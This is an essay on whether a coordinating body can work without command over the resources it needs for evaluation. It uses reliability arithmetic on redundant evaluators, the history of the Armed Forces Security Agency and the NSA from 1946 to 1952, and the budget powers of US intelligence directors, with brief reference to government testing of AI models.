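# Can a coordinating body be effective without command over evaluation resources?

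## What it means to coordinate without command

A coordinating body is an organisation meant to make the work of several others fit together. Governments set up such bodies when many agencies or companies share a job, often without giving the new body power to issue orders. The US Armed Forces Security Agency, for instance, had to coordinate the codebreaking of the Army, Navy and Air Force from 1949 to 1952 with little power to direct the services' own units. The arrangement is especially awkward for testing and analysis, because an evaluator needs the thing under test, equipment to test it with and people who understand it, and someone else may control all of these. The newest example is government testing of AI models, since private companies hold most of the strongest ones.

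### Owners, orders and consent

Evaluation resources are whatever an evaluation needs, including staff, test facilities, computing power, data, and access to the thing being tested. The owner of a resource is the unit or company that controls it. Command is the power to order an owner to use a resource in a given way. Coordination is getting separate units to fit their work together without that power.

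Suppose a dozen households on a country lane own the private wells they draw water from, and a residents' association wants every well tested each spring. The association would have command if it could order the households to open their gates on the first of May and send samples to a particular laboratory. But it has only a noticeboard, a small fund and some goodwill. It can propose a date, save two neighbours from sampling the same well twice, and offer to drive the bottles into town. If a household refuses, the association goes without that sample. This is access by consent, which the owner grants voluntarily and can narrow (the kitchen tap but not the wellhead) or withdraw.

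Suppose two neighbours share a well and each sends a water sample to a different laboratory. This is duplication, because two units are doing the same work. If one laboratory finds lead that the other missed, the duplication is also redundancy, meaning repetition that is useful because one unit catches what another misses. The laboratories' invoices would look the same whether or not the repetition was useful.

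### Means short of command

A public body with its own staff and tools depends less on others' help and can judge developers' claims for itself. It still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. A government laboratory can do a good deal with an AI model that anyone may download, but very little by itself towards pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its developer releases it.

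Under statutory access, a law obliges the owner of a resource to open it to the evaluator. This still falls short of command, because the owner need not do any work for the evaluator and can comply slowly or interpret the law narrowly. With budget certification, the coordinating body may declare another unit's budget adequate or inadequate but does not set it, so its verdict matters only if whoever sets the budget takes it into account.

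Publication is the main tool of an advisory body, which can report and recommend but cannot compel anyone to act. It puts the findings before people who do have power over the owner, such as legislators, customers or courts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of the US Congress, shows how far publication alone can go. A 2010 law requires it to report every year on federal programs with duplicative goals and to recommend consolidation. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), by the legal scholar Michael Doran, draws on the first such report, which counted 82 federal programs to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. The GAO cannot close any of them. Doran adds that Congress had known about the overlap for years and kept legislating more of it. He was writing in the year of the first report, too early to judge the later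 ones.

A duty to reply strengthens publication by requiring the recipient of a recommendation to state, usually by a deadline, whether it will act and why. The recipient may still refuse, but not by staying silent. Last, the body may have a superior, such as a president or a minister, who will give the orders that it cannot. This borrowed command lasts only while the superior stays interested, and it reaches only the owners whom the superior can direct, which often leaves out private companies.

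### Four questions

Bodies as different as a codebreaking agency and an AI testing institute become comparable if one puts the same four questions to each.

- Did the body get access to what it needed, early enough and on terms that let it do a real evaluation?
- Did it reduce wasteful duplication? A body that removes overlap and thereby loses a useful second look has done harm, so a count of merged programs does not settle this.
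- Did its findings change decisions? A report that everyone praised and nobody acted on scores low, as does one that merely confirmed a choice already made.
- When people tried to reform the body, usually to give it more power, did they succeed or did the attempt stall?

Reform belongs on the list because owners who would lose from a stronger coordinator often have a say in whether it gets stronger. Their opposing interests can both create the need for stronger powers and keep the body from getting them.

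### Seventy agreements

*Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, gives the best-known arithmetic on why joint undertakings fail. It examines a US Economic Development Administration project to create jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California, by building a hangar and a terminal. As *The EDA in Oakland* (O’Toole, 2011) recounts, the project had its money, local actors seemed well disposed and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground. Pressman and Wildavsky called the causes "prosaic and everyday". Many participants had to give clearances, and agreements had to hold after the parties reached them.

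The model assigns each agreement a probability. If a plan needs *n* agreements and each has probability *p*, the chance of getting all of them is *p* to the power *n*. With 70 agreements at 99% each, the chance is about 49%, so a plan that almost everybody favours is slightly more likely to fail than succeed. At 95% each, the chance drops below 3%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the parties' decisions are independent. If they aren't, the 49% can change a lot, even though each party is still 99% likely to agree. If all the parties follow whoever goes first, the plan succeeds 99% of the time. If refusals never coincide, so that each of the 70 parties is the only one to refuse in its own 1% of cases, it succeeds only 30% of the time. Real owners watch one another, which probably puts most cases above 49%, although a prominent refusal can also make it easier for others to refuse.

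Bargaining raises the odds further, because a first refusal is seldom final. In the more pessimistic version, the plan needs 70 agreements, each with a 95% chance. If the coordinator can go back once to anyone who refused, with the same 95% chance of success, each agreement's chance rises to 99.75%, and the whole plan's chance rises from under 3% to about 84%. Bundling agreements also helps. If the 70 agreements belong to seven owners with ten items each, and each owner has a 99% chance of settling all ten as a package, the plan succeeds about 93% of the time.

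The calculation of the improved odds leaves out the time it takes to go back to owners and what they want in return for changing their minds. The model also counts it as a success when an evaluator wins consent by dropping the most probing test.

Later scholars criticised the calculation. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that its proof depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of implementation. He suggested that success may even require organisations to depend on one another, which is nearly the opposite of the original lesson. O'Toole thinks that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards.

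These objections are right that the 49% should not be read as an estimate, but the model is useful because it shows why it matters how many consents must hold at once. A body that tests ten companies' products one by one loses a tenth of its program if one company refuses, but a joint exercise that needs all ten cannot go ahead. The body also needs each company's consent in every round of testing, so ten companies and seven rounds require seventy agreements.

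### Two evaluators who each miss 40%

A plan that requires many agreements is fragile because it fails if any one of them does. But when several evaluators check the same thing, a fault escapes only if all of them miss it. The political scientist Martin Landau defended bureaucratic overlap on this basis in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opened with an emergency landing he had lived through. The pilot told him afterwards that he had used other features of the aircraft to make up for a problem with the rudder. Landau observed that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

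Administrative reformers of Landau's day wanted government to have one unit for each task and no overlap. Landau answered them with a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole if there are enough spares. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, reproduces a passage in which Landau points out that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. The website Farnam Street quotes a simple example that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor gave later. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

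The same reasoning applies to evaluation. Suppose two evaluators work independently and each misses 40% of the faults in whatever they test, a figure chosen only for illustration. Of 1,000 faults, the first misses 400 and the second misses 40% of those, so 160, or 16%, get past both. Abolishing one evaluator as a duplicate would save salaries but raise the miss rate from 16% to 40%. Adding a third independent evaluator with the same miss rate would lower it to 6.4%.

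Another loss, harder to count, is the ability to detect error. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau as writing that with only the minimal number of parts, "error could not be detected". A lone evaluator who misses 40% of faults has no way of knowing it, because there is no other evaluator's list to compare with.

Independence carries the weight here as well, and this time relaxing it usually hurts. Two laboratories that run the same standard panel on well water will both miss a solvent that the panel does not cover, however careful they are. Let *s* be the share of all faults that neither evaluator's method can reveal. Each still misses 40% overall, so each must miss (0.4 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the faults that remain. If those remaining misses are independent, the pair together misses

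*s* + (0.4 − *s*)²/(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 20%, each evaluator misses a quarter of the visible faults. Both miss a sixteenth of them, which is 5% of all faults. Together with the 20% that neither can see, the faults missed by both come to 25%.

| Faults no evaluator's method can reveal | One evaluator misses | Two miss | Three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
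| 20% | 40% | 25% | 21% |
| 30% | 40% | 31% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Reading across a row shows why hiring more of the same evaluators soon stops helping. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general limit that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of failure below that of the common cause. For example, in 1982 volcanic ash near Jakarta stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, an aircraft that can fly on one. The engines restarted once the plane had descended out of the ash cloud.

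The table can also be too pessimistic. If the evaluators' methods differ so much that they never miss the same thing, the pair catches everything, even though each alone misses 40%. The choice of a second evaluator therefore matters more than the decision to have one.

Evaluators also know about each other, which complicates the calculation further. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear facilities may leave them less secure, because one error can defeat several layers at once, guards may slacken when others are on duty, and those who feel safer may take larger risks. Slackening alone can eliminate the gain in the example above. If having a colleague raises each evaluator's miss rate from 40% to about 63%, the two together miss about 40%, the same as one evaluator did alone.

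Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another, unlike independent technical components, and extended the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results gave some support to two of Sagan's three mechanisms. However, a simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and doesn't measure how often real inspectors slacken.

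### Is duplication waste?

According to Doran, most academic writing has held that policymakers should cut redundancy as far as they can. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to replace overlapping poverty programs with cash grants. A smaller group of legal scholars borrowed an argument from engineers and defended overlap as a failsafe when the stakes are high. Doran traced much of the overlap to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each of which gains from having its own programs. If he is right that Congress produces redundancy largely by accident, the existence of two programs is poor evidence that anyone needed a backup. Doran would keep competition at the design stage, where rival committees bring in useful information, and discourage it when the programs are carried out.

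Landau's view had not softened by 1988, when *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration. Landau and Chisholm argue that it makes no sense to economise on an organisation before finding out whether it works, and that the leaner a system is, the more damage a single failure does. They cite Chrysler, which eliminated parts inventories at a new plant and soon afterwards suffered a strike that idled 21,000 workers elsewhere. They would add redundancy only at points where independent experts find that a failure could cause a whole program to fail, and they accept that spending on reliability has an optimum.

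Much of the disagreement about redundancy comes from using the word for several arrangements, as Blanken and Lepore (2012) show for the military in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*. They distinguish these arrangements by whether the overlapping units are identical or different, and whether the superior can use everything the units produce or only the best of it. German air defence in the Second World War used fighters and anti-aircraft guns, different units whose results could be added together. The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter missiles of the 1950s were, in one general's words, "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute this duplication to the services' wish to grow. Two test teams with different methods, whose findings all reach the person who decides, resemble the German case. Two teams running the same test script for rival departments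 look more like Thor and Jupiter.

The brake-circuit argument also takes each unit's behaviour as fixed. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) instead models a game in which a political superior decides how many agencies to put on a task, and the agencies, whose goals may differ from the superior's, choose their own policies or levels of effort. This is closer to the position of a coordinator without command, whose evaluators have their own employers and loyalties.

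To tell waste from useful redundancy, a coordinator would need to see what each evaluator found on each item and count the faults that only one of them caught. It may not have those records, which are themselves an evaluation resource and belong to the resource owners.

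## The Armed Forces Security Agency, 1949 to 1952

At the end of the Second World War the United States had two complete codebreaking organisations, one in the Army and one in the Navy, with no common superior below the president. Over the next seven years officials tried three ways to make them work together: a coordinator in 1946, a merged agency under the military chiefs in 1949, and the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952. The NSA now also has a part in testing AI models. Like evaluators, codebreakers depend on access, because they can study only the messages that someone's radio stations have picked up.

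### Stations, analysts and machines

Operators at intercept stations copy down foreign radio traffic and send it to a processing centre. Analysts there work out who is talking to whom, try to break the cipher and translate the messages they decrypt. Machines test possible cipher settings much faster than people can. The stations and the centre depend on each other to produce anything readable.

Each service controlled every stage of its own signals intelligence. According to Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, the Army ended the war with eleven intercept stations and 7,848 people at its centre, Arlington Hall in Virginia. The Navy had sixteen intercept and direction-finding stations and a centre on Nebraska Avenue in Washington, where it had brought in 4,000 women from its volunteer reserve, mostly to run the machines that deciphered German submarine messages. Both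 operations shrank quickly after the war. The Navy closed ten of its sixteen stations, and its section for German ciphers fell from over 2,000 people to about 200. The State Department badly wanted the resulting intelligence but had only a small unit that studied it.

The Army and Navy had quarrelled over diplomatic messages since before the war. *The Quest for Cryptologic Centralization and the Establishment of NSA* (Burns, 2005) explains that each service wanted to keep covering these messages to protect its budget, because they were the only intercepts that interested the State Department and the White House. In 1940 the services divided the Japanese diplomatic traffic by date, with the Army processing messages from even days of the month and the Navy those from odd days. This removed the duplication but left each service with a record that was missing every other day. The arrangement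 lasted until 1942, when the Navy handed diplomatic traffic to the Army.

### The Joint Operating Plan

In August 1945 the heads of the Army and the Navy, George Marshall and Ernest King, agreed by letter to merge their codebreaking completely. Three weeks later the Navy withdrew its agreement, insisting on full control of any intelligence relevant to its own commands. The compromise was the Joint Operating Plan of 22 April 1946, which created a Coordinator of Joint Operations and left the two organisations independent.

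The services accepted even this much largely out of fear. Their budgets were collapsing and a new investigation of Pearl Harbor was closely examining military intelligence, so separate organisations with overlapping work were vulnerable. An agreement with Britain to share codebreaking, signed that March, was also based on the assumption that each country had some central control.

Under the plan, each service covered its foreign counterpart, so the Army listened to foreign armies and the Navy to foreign navies. All other targets were joint, and the coordinator divided them among the services. He also assigned each major target to a single processing centre, regardless of which service's stations had intercepted the messages.

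The coordinator was always the chief of one of the two codebreaking services, and the post rotated every year. He answered to his own service and to an interagency board, later called the United States Communications Intelligence Board, which could act only by unanimous vote. When he assigned a joint target to a receiver that a service regarded as its own, the service resisted, and he had "no enforcement authority", in Thomas Johnson's words. A service could also accept the assignment but put less effort into it, which the board was less likely to notice than an outright refusal. The services gave their own targets the best operators, round-the-clock coverage and up-to-date technical data, so when resources were short, joint targets usually suffered. This hurt the State Department, the main customer for most joint targets.

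The plan did bring some gains. Army and Navy analysts worked side by side on certain problems, and the services shifted their effort towards the Soviet Union without major upheaval. Burns also thinks that the agreement with Britain could not have been reached without the plan.

### Merger by order

In July 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, warned that the newly independent Air Force was about to add a third codebreaking organisation, with all its costs, and proposed a unified agency instead. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave the question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Rear Admiral Earl Stone. The Navy and Air Force members, who were the majority, wanted to keep roughly the 1946 arrangement. The Army members wanted one agency to do all central processing. They pointed to wartime Germany, whose rival codebreaking services were hostile to one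 another and duplicated work, and to Britain, which had a single organisation. While the committee deliberated, the Air Force founded its Security Service. In May 1949 it moved the new command to Texas, which Thomas Johnson interprets as an attempt to escape any central authority in Washington.

Louis Johnson, who became Defense Secretary in March 1949, took up the Army's minority plan within weeks. The Air Force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, switched sides, apparently after a promise that each service could keep an agency for its own needs. The new Navy secretary, whom Johnson had picked, overruled his chief of operations. On 20 May 1949 Johnson ordered the creation of the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), a step that Ralph Canine, its second director, later called "Johnson's shotgun wedding". Johnson placed the agency under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the services' heads.

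AFSA took over the Army's and the Navy's processing centres, with their analysts and machines, and the work of protecting American military communications. It could also direct the fixed intercept stations, although the services still owned, manned and administered them. The services kept their own codebreaking headquarters, the mobile stations that supported commanders in the field, and any codebreaking done close to the front. The Air Force gave up almost nothing because it had no large processing centre.

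The Navy expected the distinction between fixed and mobile stations to cause problems. Shortly before the order was issued, Stone asked General Joseph McNarney, who was handling it for the secretary, to remove the distinction. McNarney replied that he could make only editorial changes. The Joint Chiefs then chose Stone as the agency's first director, although he had signed the report against a merger and had no codebreaking experience.

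### The council between the director and the Chiefs

Louis Johnson's order gave the director a council of nine officers, three from each service, and made him its chairman. At first the council sat inside the agency and could only make recommendations, while the director drew up plans and the Joint Chiefs approved them.

On 1 September 1949, a month before AFSA took operational control of any work, the Joint Chiefs approved a new charter for the council. The council now determined policies and operating plans and sent its decisions to the director to carry out. Colonel A. C. Peterson, who headed one of AFSA's staff sections, compared the new charter with the earlier document in *Peterson's Farewell Address*, a memorandum that the NSA declassified in 2014. He wrote that the council had moved from "WITHIN" the agency to "BETWEEN" the director and the Joint Chiefs. Originally, only the Joint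 Chiefs could let a service take on codebreaking beyond a fixed list. Now the council could do so, which meant that the services could give themselves permission.

Peterson also complained about money. The services budgeted for cipher machines and AFSA budgeted for the material used in them, so a finance officer in one service could upset the planning for all three.

The council acted only by unanimous vote. Members from the same service usually voted together, so a decision in effect needed three consents rather than ten. Agreement was still difficult because most of the hard questions were about which powers the services should give up, and at least one service nearly always stood to lose. A director who could not win the council's approval could appeal only to the Joint Chiefs, who headed the same services.

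### Every station a mobile station

A service could take a station out of AFSA's control by calling it mobile, and the Air Force called all of its stations mobile. In September 1950 AFSA settled for an agreement to share the tasking of these stations. According to its text, the Air Force was not providing "any fixed intercept installation" for the director to control. Only the Navy caused no difficulties. The Army let AFSA set targets for its mobile stations, but outside emergencies it routed each instruction through several headquarters, which slowed the work.

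The Air Force also planned its own large processing centre in Texas, although processing in the United States was supposed to be AFSA's job. Stone asked the Joint Chiefs to rule on the plan, but they never did. The Air Force dropped it and soon announced others.

In the same month as the Air Force agreement, Stone proposed that AFSA direct the codebreaking done in the field. The Army had originated the merger but now rejected any such control, and Stone noted on his copy that he had never seen such a complete reversal. The Navy, which had fought the merger, now supported him. Captain Joseph Wenger, the naval officer who drafted the proposal, explained that the Army and Navy had given up centres that would take years to rebuild. The Navy, whose targets needed the most advanced analysis, now depended on AFSA and wanted it to be strong. This fits Alexander's suggestion that joint undertakings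 may work better when organisations need one another.

Stone withdrew the proposal without sending it to the Joint Chiefs. Burns concludes that Stone controlled fewer receiver positions than the 1946 coordinator had, because the older plan gave the coordinator at least some access to all of them.

### Korea

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, AFSA had no analysts working on North Korean signals and no Korean linguists, dictionaries or typewriters. Command over the stations would not have prevented this, because AFSA worked from a priority list drawn up by its customers, and Korea was fifteenth of sixteen items on the secondary part of that list. In April the Army had asked for a search for North Korean signals, and AFSA assigned one receiver position to it. The search produced 220 messages, but AFSA's analysts could not firmly identify them as North Korean until after the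 war had begun.

The agencies began duplicating each other's work once they all started on Korea. In March 1951 Stone sent two senior officials, Benson Buffham and Herbert Conley, to the Far East. They reported on 2 April that AFSA, the Army's Pacific codebreaking command and the Air Force Security Service were all working on the North Korean problem, and they urged the two services to divide certain Soviet and Chinese targets. The overlap lasted until March 1952, when the Air Force took over the Soviet and Chinese work. Some of the duplication may have been useful redundancy, but AFSA was short of receivers and linguists throughout 1951, so it probably left other work undone.

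The best results came from units outside AFSA's control. In August 1951 the Army's effort to listen to enemy voice radio near the front was rudimentary. By the end of October it had seven teams, and by June 1952 ten. A 1953 NSA review, which Burns quotes, credits the teams with warning front-line units of imminent artillery and infantry attacks and saving many lives. Here the intelligence clearly changed what commanders did.

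AFSA's civilian customers, the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had a different complaint. They wanted political and strategic intelligence but had no dependable way to tell AFSA what they needed. AFSA hosted liaison offices for its customers, but the military services had far more people in them. By 1952 the Air Force had over 100 people there, whereas the State Department had started with four in July 1951. General Charles Cabell of the Air Force later objected that State and the CIA had never properly used the existing channels, because they wanted a "revolution" instead.

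The Army deepened the distrust by proposing another office under military control to evaluate and distribute all communications intelligence. State and the CIA blocked the proposal in the interagency board in 1950 under the unanimity rule, which kept the board weak but also protected its civilian minority.

### The Brownell Committee

Stone and Canine, who succeeded him in July 1951, had both asked for more authority without success, because any change had to go through the services. The CIA and the State Department bypassed the services. On 10 December 1951 Walter Bedell Smith, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, for a review. President Harry Truman ordered one three days later.

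George Brownell, a New York lawyer, chaired the committee, which also had one member each from the State Department, the CIA and the Defense Secretary's office. The committee was to establish what each department and the Director of Central Intelligence needed from codebreaking, and to recommend how to divide the work, including whether one agency should do it for everyone. The CIA housed the committee and, with State, supplied its staff. The Joint Chiefs had no seat. They protested in February 1952 and decided to make their own study later, but never began it.

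The committee reported on 13 June 1952. It found that the merger had left four associated military codebreaking agencies, and that AFSA, the fourth, did limited work in ways that suited those who controlled the other three. The committee called the council "the boss of AFSA" and noted that AFSA relied on the services for all its communications and nearly all its intercepts. The director spent much of his time bargaining. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report, the committee found duplication among the four agencies in many areas and judged that the interagency board lacked the authority to correct it.

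The committee recommended that the director control all the services' codebreaking resources. It also recommended abolishing the council and having the agency report to the Defense Secretary instead of the Joint Chiefs. The director would hold at least three-star rank and serve at least four years, with a career civilian as deputy. The interagency board would decide most matters by majority vote, with the Director of Central Intelligence as permanent chairman.

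When asked for comments, Canine welcomed the proposals. His *Memorandum From the Director of the Armed Forces Security Agency (Canine)* singled out the authority they would give the director, which for the first time would be "commensurate with his responsibilities". Canine himself was about to receive that authority. His one major objection was to the board's voting rules. The committee wanted to keep the unanimity rule for some questions, including the protection of sources, and let the majority appeal to higher authority. Canine argued that where all had a common interest, the minority should have to seek an exception.

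The review was hardly neutral, since the CIA and State ran it and had long wanted the greater say over codebreaking that it recommended. Cabell thought the committee had overlooked AFSA's progress. The services' lack of a vote made the inquiry lopsided, but it also explains why this reform succeeded where Stone's had failed.

### What changed in October 1952

Truman adopted most of the recommendations on 24 October 1952, and the NSA replaced AFSA on 4 November with the same staff, funds and buildings. The director could now send instructions directly to the services' codebreaking units without going through their commanders. The Defense Secretary supervised the agency on behalf of the whole government, under a special committee of himself and the Secretary of State. Majority voting replaced unanimity on the interagency board, as Canine had asked. The CIA and State received two votes each,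 and the director, who had attended without a vote, received one.

| | Joint Operating Plan, 1946 | AFSA, 1949 | NSA, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central processing | Services, with tasks allotted by the coordinator | Director | Director |
| Fixed intercept stations | Services, with joint targets set by the coordinator | Services ran them, director set targets | Services ran them, director had operational control |
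| Mobile stations | Services | Services | Director, with control delegated for direct support of troops |
| Who stood above | Interagency board, by unanimity | Council of the services, by unanimity, then the Joint Chiefs | Defense Secretary, with policy from a board voting by majority |

The services still argued that field commanders must control the intelligence that directly supports them, and the Brownell Committee accepted this. The new directive required the director to delegate control for that purpose as he judged appropriate. Under the similar exception of 1949, a service could exempt its own station by labelling it mobile, but now the director decided what to delegate. The committee knew that the boundary would cause friction and relied on "sincere and intelligent cooperation between the commanders involved".

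The services also kept their own codebreaking organisations, continued to administer and supply their field stations, and went on disputing control with the NSA. The reform left the number of codebreaking agencies unchanged. Cabell tried once more to return the NSA to the Joint Chiefs' supervision, but the Defense Secretary refused. Burns wrote, in a history first published inside the NSA in 1990, that the services' remaining independence still caused problems.

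### Did AFSA fail for lack of command?

The NSA's historians do not fully agree on how well AFSA produced intelligence, which complicates the simple lesson that the coordinator and the half-empowered agency failed and that success came with the power to give orders. Burns puts AFSA's wartime contribution far below that of American codebreakers in the Second World War and says that policymakers came to see it as a basic failure. In an article for the NSA's fiftieth anniversary, David Hatch wrote that AFSA did well at producing intelligence but did not deliver the expected savings or bring the services closer together. He thought the generals in Korea had judged it unfairly, because they remembered reading high-level German and Japanese messages and assumed that anything less meant AFSA was doing a poor job. *So Power Can Be Brought into Play* (Frahm 2000) credits AFSA and the services' codebreakers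 with helping to hold the Pusan Perimeter, the corner of South Korea where American troops were trapped in August 1950.

The ciphers had also become harder to break. During 1948, before AFSA existed, the Soviet Union changed cipher systems that American codebreakers had been reading. In the autumn of 1951, North Korea adopted more sophisticated systems. AFSA could not have prevented either change, no matter how much authority its charter gave it.

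AFSA commanded the big processing centres, where analysts attacked the most difficult ciphers, but lacked command of many intercept stations. If missing authority were the main cause of its trouble, the worst results should have come from work that depended on the services. The duplication and the slow handling of instructions fit that explanation. The shortage of high-level decrypts fits it less well, since that was mostly a problem for the centres, although analysts also needed plenty of intercepted text and the services controlled much of the supply. The Army's voice teams are evidence against it, because they succeeded under the Army's own control. However, their targets were much easier and their product lost its value within hours, so we can infer little from their success about how to run an attack on Soviet ciphers.

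Comparing AFSA with the NSA cannot settle how much the NSA's new authority achieved. Hatch notes in *The Korean War* that the war brought more money and more posts to codebreaking as a whole, so the NSA would probably have produced more than the AFSA of 1950 even under the old charter. The case for command is strongest on duplication, because AFSA's own officials had identified the overlap in writing and nobody below the Joint Chiefs could end it.

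Wenger, who had helped to design the coordinator's post and then served as a deputy director of AFSA, said that the NSA would have had far more trouble at the start without the experience gained under the earlier arrangements. By 1952, he said, its officers knew fairly well what they had to do.

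## The heads of US intelligence since 1947

The 1952 reform settled who directed American codebreaking and put that director under the Defense Secretary. A different official was supposed to coordinate codebreaking with the rest of American intelligence, such as spies' reports and satellite photographs. Until 2005 this was the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA. Since then it has been the Director of National Intelligence, who does not run a spy agency. Congress gave neither official command over intelligence agencies in other departments.

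### One agency of his own

The National Security Act of 1947 was mainly about unifying the armed services. President Truman's aides kept its passage on intelligence short so that no detail could endanger the rest of the bill. Its brevity drew attention, and Congress debated almost every word but passed roughly what the White House had sent. The Act created the CIA and made its director responsible for coordinating the intelligence work of all departments. He could inspect foreign intelligence that other agencies held, combine it and pass it on. He could also advise the National Security Council on how the agencies should coordinate their work. The armed services and civilian departments kept their own intelligence units, independent of him.

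The CIA historian Michael Warner calls this "coordination without control" in *Central Intelligence* (2001). The Act and the directives that followed were much clearer about what the director must not do than what he could do, so most directors erred towards loose supervision. By law, they had access only to intelligence the departments had already gathered, and the CIA never won the power to inspect the departments' operational plans.

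The Aspin-Brown commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies in the mid-1990s, put the Defense Department agencies' share of intelligence spending at 85%. The Congressional Research Service (2004) attributes their large budgets to intercept sites and reconnaissance satellites. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) estimates that the director controlled less than 20% of total intelligence spending. By that estimate, he controlled at most about $5.3 billion of the declassified 1997 total of $26.6 billion. He had a formal say over a larger "national" program, but it covered only about two-thirds of the total, and the Defense Department funded the rest separately.

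Running the CIA gave the director his own staff but made other agencies trust him somewhat less. According to the commission's chapter *The Organizational Arrangements for the Intelligence Community*, they tended to see his attempts to settle disputes as biased towards the CIA, which gave them a further reason to resist him.

### The budget orders

In 1971 President Richard Nixon ordered a study of how the agencies worked together, partly to cut costs. James Schlesinger of the White House budget office led it and recommended a larger role for the director. Nixon's letter of 5 November 1971 and a directive of February 1972 required the director to review all intelligence spending and submit one program and budget to the White House each year. No earlier directive had given a director authority over other agencies' budgets. Warner calls the change significant, although the authority was limited.

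Nixon's successors changed who settled the national intelligence budget before it went to Congress. They also changed who could reprogram money, which means moving it to a different purpose after Congress has approved it.

| Rule | Who settled the national budget | Who could reprogram money |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's order, 1976 | A committee of three, with the director in the chair | The same committee |
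| Carter's order, 1978 | The director alone | The director, after consultation |
| Reagan's order, 1981 | The director led the drafting | The director reviewed requests |
| Intelligence Organization Act, 1992 | No agency's budget could go in without the director's approval | Agencies needed the director's approval, and he could move money himself if the White House, Congress and the affected agency's head agreed |

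The director shared Gerald Ford's committee with a senior Defense official and a member of the president's national security staff, who together could outnumber him. Jimmy Carter removed that obstacle with an order giving the director "full and exclusive responsibility" for approving the national intelligence budget, more budget authority than any other president gave the position. Less than four years later, Ronald Reagan replaced it with an order that left the director a leading role in the budget but not final approval.

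Congress put the budget powers into law in 1992, so a new president could no longer remove them by order. But the director could take money from an agency only if its head agreed, so in practice he still needed the agencies' consent, as the coordinator of 1946 had.

A 1996 law required the Defense Secretary to get the director's agreement when choosing the heads of the NSA and of the agencies for spy satellites and imagery. The director also gained a legal say in how the country used its imagery satellites. But in the same year, Congress moved the CIA's imagery analysts into a new Defense Department agency, so the director lost daily control of them.

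In 1998 George Tenet, director since the previous year, sent the other agencies a directive compiling the legal passages on which his authority rested. Warner takes its length as a sign that the director had far more legal backing than in 1946, but thinks that if he had to quote it all to his colleagues, his authority "still had far to go".

### 340 recommendations

Proposals to reorganise American intelligence are about as old as the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* explains that few major plans came from inside the agencies, because the director had limited authority and the State and Defense Departments had great influence.

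Zegart measured how far reform got in the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001. She looked for major unclassified reports published from January 1991 onwards on the CIA, the FBI, the intelligence agencies as a whole or counterterrorism. She started with fourteen that a congressional inquiry had listed, dropped seven that were classified, came out too late or covered agencies outside her project, and added five from a reference work and interviews. The resulting twelve reports contained 559 recommendations. She excluded 20 that proposed no definite step or dealt narrowly with saving money, and 25 whose outcome she could not establish. Of the remaining 514, 340 concerned the intelligence agencies.

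To find out what had happened to each recommendation, she consulted government documents and interviewed people who had worked on the reports or in the affected agencies. She used at least two sources for each and, if they disagreed, recorded the more favourable answer.

| Outcome by September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
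| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successful recommendations were only for further study of a problem. The reports also overlapped a good deal, since 94 of the 340 recommendations were for better coordination among the agencies or between them and the rest of the government.

Lack of time does not explain the result, because at least 298 of the 340 recommendations came from reports published by the end of 1999, more than a year and a half before the attacks. A more serious weakness is that the count gives a minor change in procedure the same weight as a new chain of command. It also treats every recommendation as worth carrying out, although the reports sometimes conflicted. For example, nine recommended more aggressive human intelligence and one recommended less. Zegart accepts that some proposals now look shortsighted, but she preferred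 a count because it spared her from judging with hindsight which reforms were good.

The figures show that reform stalled, but not that a lack of command caused it. The FBI's own strategic plan supplied 54 of the 340 recommendations, and many of those were changes that the FBI could have started by itself. Zegart blames the habits of organisations, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and a system of government that makes legislation hard to pass. In the late 1990s, for example, Tenet required officers to serve in another agency before they could reach the senior ranks. According to Zegart, every agency ignored him, including the CIA, which he commanded.

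### Tenet's memo

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and killed 224 people. On 4 December Tenet wrote in a memorandum, "We are at war", and said he wanted "no resources or people spared" in the CIA or the other intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the memorandum had "little overall effect".

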